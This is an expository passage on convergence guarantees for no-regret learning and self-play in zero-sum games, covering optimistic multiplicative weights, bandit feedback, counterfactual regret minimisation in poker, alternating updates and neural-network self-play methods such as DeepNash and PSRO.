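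Any bound for the averages now applies to the strategies in use. With optimistic multiplicative weights as the private algorithm, a step size of 1/2 and payoffs between 0 and 1, the gap in every round T is at most 2 ln(mn)/T. If each player has ten actions, the gap stays below 0.01 from round 922 onwards. Earlier methods with a rate of 1/T had constants that grew polynomially with the number of actions instead of logarithmically. Each player's dynamic regret is also of order log T for a given game size, because the gaps add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ….

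The method depends on both players using it. If the opponent abruptly changes strategy instead of playing an average, the recovered payoffs can be as large as t. As a safeguard, the paper proposes tracking regret and switching to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if regret grows faster than it could against a cooperating opponent. The method also multiplies observation errors by t, so an error of 0.01 in round 1,000 becomes an error of about 10. The players still have to compute averages, which is hard for strategies represented by neural networks. Extragradient and optimistic gradient avoid averaging, and they also work when payoffs are concave rather than linear.

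### Why optimistic multiplicative weights can be arbitrarily slow

Optimistic multiplicative weights makes the current strategies converge even without the reduction, as Daskalakis and Panageas proved for games with a unique equilibrium. Its regret bound is better than that of gradient methods in games with many actions, so one might expect it to have a good uniform rate for current strategies as well. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, prove that with a fixed step size it has none at all. With the players' roles swapped to fit the convention used here, their example is

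| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1/2 + δ | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 1/2 | 1 |

where δ is small and positive. At equilibrium, the row player uses row 1 with probability just under 1/2, and the column player uses column 1 with probability 1/(1 + δ), which is almost 1. Both players start at 1/2.

1. Row 2 is much better at first, so the row player moves away from row 1. That makes column 1 cheaper, and the column player moves towards it. With small steps, the probability of row 1 falls to about 0.07 before the column player passes 1/(1 + δ).
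2. Row 1 is now the better row, but never by more than δ per round. The row player therefore needs on the order of 1/δ rounds to get back to 1/2. Column 1 is clearly cheaper throughout this time, so its lead in the column player's totals also grows to order 1/δ.
3. Once the row player passes 1/2, column 2 becomes cheaper. But the column player hardly reacts until column 1's lead has been used up, and the row player keeps moving in the meantime. The overshoot mirrors the approach, so the probability of row 1 rises to about 0.93.

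At that point the duality gap is more than 0.4. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this happens after roughly 5,000 rounds, and dividing δ by 100 makes it take about 100 times as many. So no single bound that tends to zero can hold for all 2 by 2 games. Counting the latest payoff twice barely changes a lead built up over thousands of rounds.

Optimistic gradient doesn't build up such a lead. It starts each step from the current strategy, so once the probability of column 1 reaches 1, further payoffs in its favour have no effect. When column 2 becomes the better choice, the column player starts moving towards it at once. Cai and colleagues call this property forgetfulness. They also test a close relative of optimistic gradient that computes its strategy from total payoffs. It is slow in the same games, which suggests that the cause is memory rather than the shape of the steps. They conjecture that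 shrinking the step size wouldn't help.

An algorithm can also converge at a uniform rate without forgetting past rounds. The averaging reduction runs the same optimistic multiplicative weights, keeps all past rounds, and has a uniform rate of (log d)/T, where d is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. It achieves this rate because the overshoots cancel in the averages.

The three kinds of convergence also differ in the slow game. During the long climb back to 1/2, the gap stays at only about δ for thousands of rounds, although the row player's probabilities are far from equilibrium. Then the gap grows. Cai and colleagues (2025) show that the average gap over T rounds has no uniform bound that shrinks faster than 1/log T, but that the smallest gap has a uniform bound of order T^(−1/6) in 2 by 2 games with a fully mixed equilibrium. If δ is the smallest equilibrium probability,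 some early round has a gap of order δ, and the smallest gap is later at most of order T^(−1/4)/√δ. The smaller of these two bounds is at most of order T^(−1/6) for every δ.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, measure progress with an energy function like the one for matching pennies. Ordinary multiplicative weights never lowers the energy. For small enough step sizes, they prove that each round of the optimistic version lowers it by between 1/20 and 5/4 of

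η² × (variance of the row player's payoffs + variance of the column player's payoffs),

where each variance is taken over the player's own actions, with their current probabilities. A player who is almost certain to use one action has almost no variance. In the slow game, the probability of column 2 falls to about 10^(−30) for δ = 0.01, and the two rows' payoffs differ by at most δ. Over the whole climb, the energy therefore falls by no more than a small multiple of ηδ, and play follows nearly the same loop as ordinary multiplicative weights.

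In games with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium, this analysis gives geometric convergence at a rate exponentially small in 1/δ. Lazarsfeld and colleagues construct games where this dependence is unavoidable. They also improve the bound on the smallest gap in 2 by 2 games to order T^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. But no similar bound holds for the strategies' distance from equilibrium. For every T, there is a 2 by 2 game in which players who start from uniform strategies stay at a total variation distance of at least 1/3 from equilibrium throughout the first T rounds.

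### The price of bandit feedback

When players see only the payoff of the action they took, the current strategies converge much more slowly than the averages. The table gives the best possible rates after t rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and the number of rounds needed to reach a gap of 0.01 if all constants were 1.

| What converges | What players see | Rate | Rounds for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
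| Average strategies | own payoff | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Current strategies, in expectation | own payoff | t^(−1/3) | 1 million |
| Current strategies, with high probability | own payoff | t^(−1/4) | 100 million |
| Current strategies, with high probability | own payoff and opponent's action | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

Fiegel and colleagues prove the lower bounds for current strategies with a 2 by 2 game in which one player's good play keeps the other from learning. Written as the row player's chances of winning 1, the game is

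| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1/3 + ε | 2/3 − ε |
| **Row 2** | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The players don't know whether the small number ε is positive or negative. In either case, the column player's equilibrium strategy is to play each column with probability 1/2. The row player's equilibrium strategy is to play row 1 with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which requires learning ε to within a small error.

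Suppose the column player uses column 1 with probability 1/2 + d. Row 1 then wins with probability 1/2 − d/3 + 2dε, and row 2 with probability 1/2 + d/3. The unknown ε appears only in the product 2dε, so if the column player is at equilibrium (d = 0), the row player learns nothing about ε, however long they play. Otherwise, detecting a difference of order dε among random wins and losses takes about 1/(dε)² rounds, so after T rounds the row player's error in estimating ε is of order 1/(d√T).

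If only the average strategies have to converge, the column player can make large deviations in both directions, and the error is of order T^(−1/2). If the current strategies must have a gap of at most f, then neither the deviation size d nor the row player's error, which is of order 1/(f√T), can be much larger than f. Hence f² is at least of order T^(−1/2), and f is at least of order T^(−1/4).

A bound on the expected gap allows rare, large deviations. If the column player deviates strongly with probability r in each round, this adds about r to the expected gap and produces about rT informative rounds, which leave an error of order 1/√(rT). The added gap and the error are of the same order when r = T^(−1/3). Fiegel and colleagues reach this rate, up to logarithmic factors. In their scheme, both players run a bandit learning algorithm in a fraction t^(−1/3) of rounds and play the algorithm's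 average strategies in the rest. The players need a shared random number to explore in the same rounds.

The averaging reduction can't recover payoffs exactly under bandit feedback, so *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* estimates them by holding the t-th average strategy fixed for a phase of about t⁴ rounds. After T rounds, the players have completed about T^(1/5) phases. The gap after k phases is of order 1/k, so the convergence rate is T^(−1/5).

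Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, were the first to achieve a t^(−1/4) rate in every round with high probability and without coordination. They use a penalty of −Σ log xᵢ, whose strength shrinks at about the same rate as the gap. The penalty grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, so every action stays in use and dividing payoffs by small probabilities does less damage.

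### Seeing the opponent's actions

The gap between averages and current strategies disappears if players also see which action the opponent took. In the game with the unknown ε, the row player can then record the results against each column separately. If the column player chooses each column with probability 1/2, the row player gets plenty of data on both and learns ε to within order T^(−1/2) without any deviation from equilibrium.

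Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) turn this into an algorithm in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*. The players divide the rounds into periods of doubling length. At the start of each period, they use data from the previous period to estimate every entry of the matrix, solve the estimated game with the same logarithmic penalty, and play the solution until the period ends. With high probability, the gap after t rounds is of order d²/√t up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of actions per player. In experiments on two security games with up to 61 actions per player, the algorithm had a smaller gap than five alternatives over ten million rounds.

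Exploration remains harder than in a one-player problem, because players can't judge a pair of actions just by playing it. The same paper illustrates this with a game whose rows, in the notation used here, are (0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, ε) and (0, −ε, 0). If both players use action 3, the payoff is 0, but the row player could earn ε by switching to action 2. To discover this, the row player has to try action 2, which loses 1 against action 1. Players who discard actions that look bad early on may therefore never find out that their current pair isn't an equilibrium. The logarithmic penalty prevents this by keeping some probability on every action.

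*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) improves the dependence on the number of actions and proves a rate that is optimal in both d and t, up to logarithmic factors.

These fast rates don't contradict the theorem of Muthukumar and colleagues that current strategies can't reliably converge when players see only each other's actions. The theorem applies to rules with regret of order √T against every opponent, and the period-by-period algorithm lacks this property. Even against a predictable opponent, it would learn the matrix and settle close to the equilibrium strategy, so its regret could grow in proportion to T.

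## Does the result hold in games with many moves and hidden information?

The theorem covers every finite two-player zero-sum game, including two-player poker, because one can write any such game as a payoff matrix. But the matrix for a game with many moves is far too large to use, so practical solvers run a small no-regret learner at every decision. The guarantee still holds as long as the players never forget what they did or saw.

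### Game trees and complete plans

A game tree records every way a game can unfold. At each branching point a player or chance acts, and each endpoint has a payoff. When some information is hidden, a player can't always tell which branching point the game has reached. An information set is a group of branching points that look the same to the player who has to move, so the player must choose each action with the same probability at all of them.

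Kuhn poker is a toy game with three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and get one card. Player 1 passes or bets another chip, and after a pass, player 2 may pass or bet. A player who faces a bet either calls by matching it or folds and loses one chip. The player with the higher card wins two chips after a call, or one if both players passed. Each player has six information sets, one for each of three cards in each of two betting situations.

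A complete plan specifies an action for every information set. In Kuhn poker, each player has two actions at each of six information sets, which gives 2⁶ = 64 plans. The game is therefore a 64 by 64 matrix whose entries are the expected payoffs over all deals, and everything proved about matrix games applies to it. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets. Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards and two betting rounds, has 288 information sets and more than 10⁸⁶ plans, according to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017). The number of rounds multiplicative weights needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans, which is about 200 here, but no computer can store a weight for each plan.

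Players with perfect recall remember their earlier actions and what they knew at the time. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that such players lose nothing by choosing probabilities separately at each information set instead of mixing complete plans. A strategy in Leduc hold'em therefore needs only a few hundred sets of probabilities. Linear programming can solve the game in this compact form, but Bowling and colleagues note that efficient versions need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets.

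### Regret at a single decision

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) needs memory only in proportion to the number of information sets. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced it in 2007. At each information set I, the algorithm gives every action a a counterfactual value:

v(I, a) = Σ over states h in I of (probability that chance and the opponent lead to h) × (expected payoff after a at h).

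The formula leaves out the player's own probability of reaching h, as if the player had deliberately played to get there. After each round, the regret for an action changes by its counterfactual value minus the current strategy's value. Regret matching then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, or uniformly if no regret is positive.

Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker has a queen, passes and then faces a bet. Player 2 has either the jack or the king, and each deal has probability 1/6. In round 1, both players choose each action with probability 1/2, so player 2 bets half of the time with either card. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so its expected value is 0. Folding always loses 1.

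Player 2 also learns from round 1. With the jack, a bet lost 0.5 on average, while a pass lost 1. With the king, a bet won 1.5 and a pass won 1. Player 2 therefore always bets in round 2 with either card.

| Player 1, queen, facing a bet | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of deal and bet, jack | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Probability of deal and bet, king | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Value of calling | 0 | 0 |
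| Value of folding | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| Probability of calling | 1/2 | 1 |
| Value of the strategy in use | −1/12 | 0 |
| Total regret for calling | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Total regret for folding | −1/12 | −5/12 |

Calling every time can't be part of an equilibrium, because player 2 would respond by bluffing less. At equilibrium, player 2 always bets with the king but only a third of the time with the jack. Calling is then worth (1/18)(2) − (1/6)(2) = −2/9, and folding is worth −(1/18 + 1/6) = −2/9, so player 1 is indifferent.

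In round 1, opening with a bet did better than passing, so in round 2 player 1 always bets with the queen and never reaches this decision. The regrets still change, because counterfactual value leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the decision. If it included that probability, learning would stop at every decision the player avoids, even if they avoid it only because they played badly there earlier.

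### From local regret to total regret

The local regrets are useful because they limit the player's total regret. Suppose a player looks back at an information set I and asks how much a better plan from there on would have earned. The improvement has two parts: what the player would have gained by choosing another action at I and then continuing as before, and what the player would have gained by also improving the later decisions. The best plan has to make all these changes together, so it can't gain more than the sum of the largest gains from each change on its own. Hence

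regret from I onwards ≤ local regret at I + sum of the positive regrets from the next information sets onwards.

Starting with the last decisions and working back to the first, Zinkevich and colleagues conclude that the total regret is at most the sum of the positive local regrets. If payoffs span a range Δ and a player has k information sets with at most m actions each, regret matching gives

Regret ≤ Δ k √(mT).

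The identity from the matrix game then turns the two players' regrets into the duality gap of their averages.

In Kuhn poker the payoffs run from −2 to 2, so this bound is 4 × 6 × √(2T) ≈ 34√T per player. It guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after about 46 million rounds. Zinkevich and colleagues tighten the bound for poker by including the probability of each deal. For any fixed sequence of bets, these probabilities add up to 1 over all the cards a player might hold, so the factor of 6 becomes 2, the number of betting situations per player. The tighter bound guarantees the same gap after about 5 million rounds. A larger deck wouldn't increase that number, although each round would take longer to compute.

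### Averaging over the whole game

The theorem is about the average over complete plans. As in a matrix game, a player can use it by replaying the strategy of a random past round, here from the first move to the last. Translated into probabilities at each information set, the average becomes

average(I, a) = Σₜ πᵗ(I) σᵗ(I, a) / Σₜ πᵗ(I),

where σᵗ(I, a) is the probability of action a in round t and πᵗ(I) is the probability that the player's own earlier choices lead to I. In the Kuhn example, player 1 passes with the queen half of the time in round 1 and never in round 2. Round 2 therefore has no weight, and the average probability of calling is 1/2. A plain average of the two rounds would give 3/4.

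Plain averaging can even combine two unexploitable strategies into an exploitable one. Suppose player 1 either stops, for a payoff of 0, or continues to a game of matching pennies, winning 1 if the choices match and losing 1 if they don't. The value of the whole game is 0. In round 1, player 1 always stops but would have played heads after continuing. In round 2, player 1 always continues and then tosses a fair coin. Neither strategy is exploitable. The correct average continues half of the time and then tosses a fair coin, so it isn't exploitable either. The plain average also continues half of the time, but then plays heads with probability 3/4. An opponent who always plays tails wins an average of 1/2 per game of matching pennies. Because player 1 continues only half of the time, the exploitability is 1/4.

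This weighting by the player's own choices is separate from any weighting of rounds by age, which solvers can add on top.

### What poker solvers have computed

Zinkevich and colleagues applied CFR to limit hold'em, a form of two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. The full game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets, so they grouped similar hands together and solved a simplified version with 57 million. The program ran for two billion rounds, sampling the cards instead of going through every deal. The resulting strategy's exploitability was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. This figure applies only to the simplified game. An opponent in the full game can tell apart hands that the simplification merges, and might win more.

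Their results also show that winning matches is poor evidence of low exploitability. PsOpti4 was the stronger half of the winning entry in the 2006 computer poker competition. Their best CFR program beat it by 55 thousandths per hand, but they also calculated strategies that beat it by 175.

Eight years later, Cepheus solved limit hold'em without merging any hands that differ strategically. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) describe its algorithm, CFR+, in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*. CFR+ differs from CFR in four ways. It doesn't sample, it weights round t by t in the average, it updates the players in turn, and it replaces regret matching with regret matching⁺. Regret matching⁺, which they consider the most important change, resets negative regret to zero after every round. In the Kuhn example, folding has a regret of −5/12 after two rounds, and ordinary regret matching won't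 use it until its regret rises above zero. Under regret matching⁺ its regret is already zero, so the player starts folding as soon as folding does better than the current strategy. The proven regret bound is the same, but convergence is much faster in practice.

Cepheus ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days. Its exploitability, averaged over the two seats, is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so the duality gap is about 1.97 thousandths. The program's developers calculated this figure for the whole game by directly computing a best response to Cepheus. To judge whether it is close enough to zero, Bowling and colleagues imagine a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. An edge of up to about one thousandth of a big blind per hand would still be indistinguishable from luck, so they call the game "essentially weakly solved".

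No comparable figure exists for no-limit hold'em, because players choose their bet sizes and the game tree is too large to compute an exact best response. Libratus, which also builds on CFR, beat four leading professionals at this game over 120,000 hands in 2017. The win is strong evidence that Libratus plays better than people do, but it doesn't establish a limit on how much a best-responding opponent could win against it.

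The same is true of Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares that their pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) reports that Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength and beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4. Before each move, Obscuro builds a partial game tree from a sample of the positions consistent with what it has seen, uses an ordinary chess engine to estimate the values of the positions where the tree ends, and solves the resulting game with a version of CFR+.

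Obscuro then uses the current strategy, for which the convergence theorem gives no guarantee, instead of the average. Zhang and Sandholm measured the gap of the current strategies within these partial trees, and it was typically worth about half a pawn. They call their way of cutting down the tree unsafe in the worst case, so this measurement doesn't bound exploitability in the full game. The program also departs from the computed strategy by choosing among at most three of the most likely moves. This restriction helped in practice, as the full program scored 70% against a version without it.

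### Players who update in turn

With simultaneous updates, both players compute their next strategies from the previous round. With alternating updates, the row player updates first, and the column player then responds to the row player's new strategy. Cepheus and Libratus both used alternating updates. In *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, Li and Huang (2026) write that alternation is usually faster by one to two orders of magnitude and that this speed-up is largely unexplained.

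The theorem from the matrix game doesn't apply directly to alternating updates. The row player's regret scores xᵗ against yᵗ, but the column player's regret scores the older strategy yᵗ⁻¹ against xᵗ. The payments therefore no longer cancel, and the identity becomes

T × gap(x̄, ȳ) = R₁ + R₂ + Σₜ (xᵗ)ᵀA(yᵗ − yᵗ⁻¹).

The last term is the sum of the changes in the row player's payoff caused by the column player's updates. With regret matching⁺, an update never raises the row player's payoff from the strategy that the update responds to. The term is therefore zero or negative, and the averages still converge, at a proven rate of 1/√T.

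There is no such result for Obscuro's algorithm, which uses predictive regret matching⁺. This method counts the latest change in regret a second time when it computes the next strategy, much as optimistic multiplicative weights does with payoffs. With a prediction, the extra term can be positive or negative. According to *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, nobody has proved in general that the averages or the current strategies converge under alternating updates, even in matrix games.

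That paper, from November 2026, proves convergence for a small modification that gives the latest change half as much extra weight. In every finite matrix game with alternating updates, the gap of the average strategies then shrinks at a rate of 1/T, the smallest gap so far shrinks at 1/√T, and the current strategies converge to a single equilibrium, even if the game has several. The proof scores each strategy against the opponent's strategies both before and after the opponent's update. With this scoring, the payoffs cancel again except for a fixed amount from the start and end of play.

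The order of updates can also determine whether the current strategies converge. The paper's example is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that loses 4 to rock and 3 to paper or scissors. Both players start from uniform strategies and use the half-prediction rule. With simultaneous updates, both move to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0) after the first round. They never play the fourth action again, but it has already moved them away from the equilibrium of the remaining game. The game is symmetric, so they keep using identical strategies, and in the long run the duality gap stays at or above 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. With alternating updates, the same rule converges to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0).

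Li and Huang (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, find a milder version of this difference in a related algorithm whose effective step size settles on its own. Near an equilibrium, the current strategies converge if the step size settles below 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with simultaneous updates or 2/3 with alternating ones, in units that depend on the game. In some of their alternating runs, the step size settled between the two limits and the strategies converged. When Li and Huang restarted these runs from there with simultaneous updates, the strategies moved away from the equilibrium.

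Alternation speeds up convergence partly because of how the row player's new strategy enters the column player's regrets. A common explanation is that alternation acts like optimism, since the column player sees the new strategy instead of guessing it. Li and Huang tested this by giving the column player the same information as a temporary prediction instead of a permanent addition to the regrets. In a family of 2 by 2 games, this version ended with a gap between 5 and 154 times as large as with alternation, so seeing the new strategy isn't enough to explain the speed-up.

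The convergence theorem for the half-prediction rule covers matrix games, so it applies to the matrix of complete plans but not to CFR, which runs the rule separately at each information set. The evidence for CFR is experimental. Across 15 games, mostly forms of poker and other games with hidden information, the half-prediction version needed fewer rounds than the full-prediction version in 20 of 33 comparisons and more in 6.

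### When a player forgets

Real games can involve a player without perfect recall. For example, two bridge partners who can't see each other's cards behave like one forgetful player. Suppose such a player chooses left or right twice and has forgotten the first choice when making the second. The opponent, who sees neither choice, guesses left or right. The forgetful player wins 1 if both choices agree and the guess is wrong, and otherwise loses 1.

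Suppose the player always goes left twice and the opponent always guesses left. Changing only one of the player's choices wouldn't help, because the two choices would then disagree. Both local regrets are therefore zero and give CFR no reason to change the strategy. But going right twice would have won every round, so the player's total regret is 2 per round. A player with perfect recall would have two separate information sets for the second choice. The one after right would have a regret of 2 per round for going right again, and once the player had learned to do that, going right at the start would look better too. The proof of the regret bound relies on this separation, because it assumes that different actions lead to different later information sets.

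Averaging also fails, because separate probabilities at each information set can't reproduce an average over complete plans. A player who tosses one coin to decide between left twice and right twice wins half the time whatever the opponent guesses, and no strategy can guarantee more. But this requires remembering the result of the toss. If the player instead goes left with probability p the first time and, independently, q the second time, the chance of winning is pq against a guess of right and (1 − p)(1 − q) against a guess of left. Their product is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. If the player can use only such independent probabilities, the game has no equilibrium.

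Solvers in poker competitions have nevertheless used simplified games in which the players forget some of their earlier cards, because this saves memory. Bowling and colleagues call these simplifications powerful but unsound.

### Games with changing states

In a Markov game, both players see the current state, and their two actions determine the payoff and the probabilities of the next state. The same state can come up after many histories. A strategy that depends only on the current state is compact, but it treats these histories alike. A player who learns one strategy per state is therefore forgetful in the sense above. Keeping a separate information set for every history would restore perfect recall, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the game.

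When one program controls both players and knows the rules, it can avoid the problem by working backwards. At the last step, each state is an ordinary matrix game, which two no-regret learners can solve to within a gap of ε. Their results become the payoffs for reaching those states, so the step before also becomes a set of ordinary matrix games. With H steps, the errors add up to a gap of at most 2Hε in the whole game. For a game with 100 states and 50 steps, the program solves 5,000 small matrix games, however many histories the game has. Lloyd Shapley used a similar recursion in 1953 to show that Markov games that end with some probability at every step have a value, and that players can secure it with strategies that depend only on the current state.

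Keeping regret low against an arbitrary opponent is much harder. Suppose an episode has 20 steps and two states, red and blue, and the learner presses one of two buttons at each step. The opponent has a secret sequence of 20 buttons and makes hidden moves that decide which colour each button leads to. Before each episode, the opponent tosses a coin for every step but the last to decide which colour will mean "correct so far". While the learner follows the sequence, the game moves to that colour. From the first mistake on, it moves to the other colour at each step. At the last step, blue always means "correct" and gives the learner a reward of 1, while red gives 0.

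The learner sees random colours on the way and finds out only whether all 20 buttons were right. There are about a million possible sequences, so finding the right one takes about half a million episodes on average, and each extra step doubles that number. Until the learner finds it, regret grows by 1 per episode, because always pressing the secret sequence would have earned 1 every time.

In 2020, Yu Bai, Chi Jin and Tiancheng Yu showed that computation is an obstacle too, because learning a best response to a fixed opponent in a Markov game can be as hard as finding a hidden parity rule in noisy data, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Approximating an equilibrium by self-play is easier, because both players follow the prescribed algorithm and neither tries to make the game hard to learn. The three researchers gave a self-play algorithm that reaches an approximate equilibrium when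 the players don't know the rules in advance. The amount of play it needs grows in proportion to the number of states times the sum of the two players' numbers of actions, and only polynomially with the length of the game.

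## Does self-play training of neural networks inherit the guarantee?

The self-play methods described so far store separate numbers for every information set or state. That is impossible for the board game Stratego, whose game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ states (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). Programs for such games instead use a neural network, which takes in what the player can see and computes a probability for each action. Developers often train the network with a policy gradient method. They have it play a batch of games against itself, adjust its parameters slightly to make the actions that led to wins more likely, and repeat. They usually deploy the network as it stands after the last update.

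### Checking the conditions

The identity between regret and the duality gap holds for any sequence of strategies, including the successive networks in a training run, if a player picks one of them at random before each game. But ordinary self-play doesn't meet the theorem's other conditions.

The latest network represents the current strategy, not the average of past ones, so it may circle an equilibrium or spiral away from it. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, add that some learning methods can't represent a mixed strategy, because they estimate the value of each action and always take the best one. In rock-paper-scissors, any strategy that always plays the same action is as exploitable as possible.

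Self-play training of neural networks has no regret bound. In multiplicative weights, each action has its own weight, which depends only on that action's payoffs. In a network, the same parameters determine play in every position, so an update that improves one decision can make another worse. The bound for counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) doesn't apply either, because that bound adds up the regrets of decisions that the player can adjust separately.

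Finally, payoffs are linear in the probabilities of complete plans but not in a network's parameters, so averaging parameters is different from averaging strategies. For example, suppose a network with two parameters, u and v, plays heads with probability 1/(1 + exp(−uv)). With parameters (3, 3) or (−3, −3), it plays heads 99.99% of the time, but with their average, (0, 0), it plays heads only half the time.

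### When parameters encode a simple game

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, study how much of the guarantee still holds when the parameters are complicated but the underlying game is simple. In their basic case, the game is 2 by 2 and has a mixed equilibrium (p, q). The row player has a list of parameters θ and plays row 1 with probability f(θ). The column player has parameters φ and plays column 1 with probability g(φ). Both f and g can be any smooth functions.

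If both players continuously follow the gradient of their own payoff, the probabilities change at the rates

f′ = v |∇f|² (g − q) and g′ = −v |∇g|² (f − p),

where v is a constant that depends on the payoff matrix. Without the factors |∇f|² and |∇g|², play would move in circles around the equilibrium. The factors speed up or slow down each player's movement but never reverse it. Flokas and colleagues prove that a version of the energy from matching pennies stays constant, and that play follows a closed loop.

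The average strategies still reach equilibrium. The gradient keeps θ on a single curve, and f alone determines the position on that curve, so |∇f|² depends only on f. Dividing the first equation by |∇f|² makes its left side the rate of change of a function of f and its right side v(g − q). That function returns to its starting value after a complete loop, so the average of g over the loop is exactly q. By the same argument, the average of f is p. These are averages of the probabilities, and averaging the parameters instead would usually give a different strategy.

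All of this requires a "safe" start, from which each player can reach their equilibrium probability by moving along the gradient. Otherwise, play can get stuck. In matching pennies, suppose the row player's parameters start near a local maximum of f, where the probability of heads is 0.4, and the column player's start near a local maximum of g, where it is 0.9. Both players would gain from playing heads more often, so their gradient steps lead to these maxima and stop there. Their average strategies therefore stay near 0.4 and 0.9. At the maxima, the duality gap is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1, so the players' total regret grows by 1 per round even though both gradients are zero. Flokas and colleagues show that play can get stuck in this way from a set of starting points with positive volume.

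Their results for more than two actions assume that each action has its own parameters, and they find that play then repeatedly returns close to its starting point. With discrete steps and S-shaped functions like the one in the tiny network, the energy never falls, so play can't settle at the equilibrium unless it starts there. Networks for real games share parameters across actions and positions, so even the positive result about averages doesn't cover them.

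### Training a second network on past play

One remedy is to approximate the missing average. In neural fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, one network learns a best response to the opponent's average strategy. A second network, which is the one to deploy, learns to imitate the first one's past play.

Training a second network to imitate the first roughly solves the weighting problem from Kuhn poker, where the average at a decision must give more weight to rounds in which the player's own choices led there. If the second network learns from a random sample of the decisions the first network faced, those rounds supply more examples. The weights aren't exact, because the number of examples also depends on how often the opponent's play led to the decision.

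Deep CFR replaces the tables of CFR with networks. One network learns to predict the regrets, and another learns the average strategy from stored examples. Perolat and colleagues point out that an exact average would require storing the network from every round, while a learned average adds errors. Deep CFR also examines all of a player's actions at each decision it visits, which is impractical when there are many. Later versions follow one action at a time and correct for this by dividing the result by the action's probability, as bandit algorithms do. These corrections multiply over a game, so if a player has made 100 moves, each with probability 1/2, the correction factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A network can hardly learn from numbers that vary so much.

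### Keeping a population

Another approach stores a limited number of past strategies and chooses carefully how to mix them. The double oracle algorithm starts with one strategy per player and repeats three steps:

1. Play all stored strategies against each other and record the results in a payoff matrix.
2. Compute an equilibrium of that small matrix, which gives a mixture of stored strategies for each player.
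3. Find a best response to each mixture and add it to the list.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both lists start with rock. The best response is paper, which beats rock, so the equilibrium of the enlarged matrix is pure paper. The best response to paper is scissors. Adding it gives both lists all three actions, and the equilibrium becomes (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A player who trains only against the latest strategy would instead go from scissors back to rock and keep cycling.

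Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), from 2017, use the same steps with networks but replace the exact best response with one trained by reinforcement learning. Each new network therefore requires a full training run, and Perolat and colleagues warn that an optimal mixture may need a number of networks exponential in the number of states. Trained responses also make it harder to know when to stop. The algorithm has found an equilibrium once no exact best response gains anything, but if a trained response gains nothing, training may just have failed to find the weakness.

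AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II, trained several networks at once using a method that Perolat and colleagues describe as inspired by PSRO.

### Regularised updates

The third approach makes the current strategy converge, so no average is needed. DeepNash, the Stratego program by Perolat and colleagues, does this with the method described earlier, which keeps the penalty and moves the reference whenever learning settles. They illustrate it with matching pennies, using a penalty strength of 0.2 and starting both players' references at a 99.9% probability of heads. Learning settles at 89.6% for the player who wants to match and 26.3% for the other. With these as the new references, the same calculation gives about 47% and 39%, and the next gives 48% and 50%.

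Perolat and colleagues state their convergence proof for matrix games in continuous time. DeepNash uses a network to approximate each step, and it changes the reference policy after a fixed number of updates, whether or not learning has settled. The developers also remove low-probability actions, because the network never assigns an action a probability of exactly zero and some of these unlikely actions are bad mistakes. They describe DeepNash as converging to an approximate equilibrium, but they also call computing a best response in Stratego intractable. Their evidence is therefore its results against particular opponents rather than a measurement of its distance from equilibrium.

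Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and others published in 2023, does without separate stages. At each decision, the new strategy is the one that maximises

expected value − α KL(new, reference) − (1/η) KL(new, current).

The α term penalises leaving the reference, and the 1/η term limits the step size. Rudolph and colleagues noticed that standard policy gradient methods already do much the same. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for example, gives a bonus for randomness, which acts like a penalty for leaving a uniform reference. It also clips each update so that no action's probability changes too much at once. They suspected that PPO had a bad reputation in games with hidden information mainly because nobody had tuned it properly.

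### Seven thousand training runs

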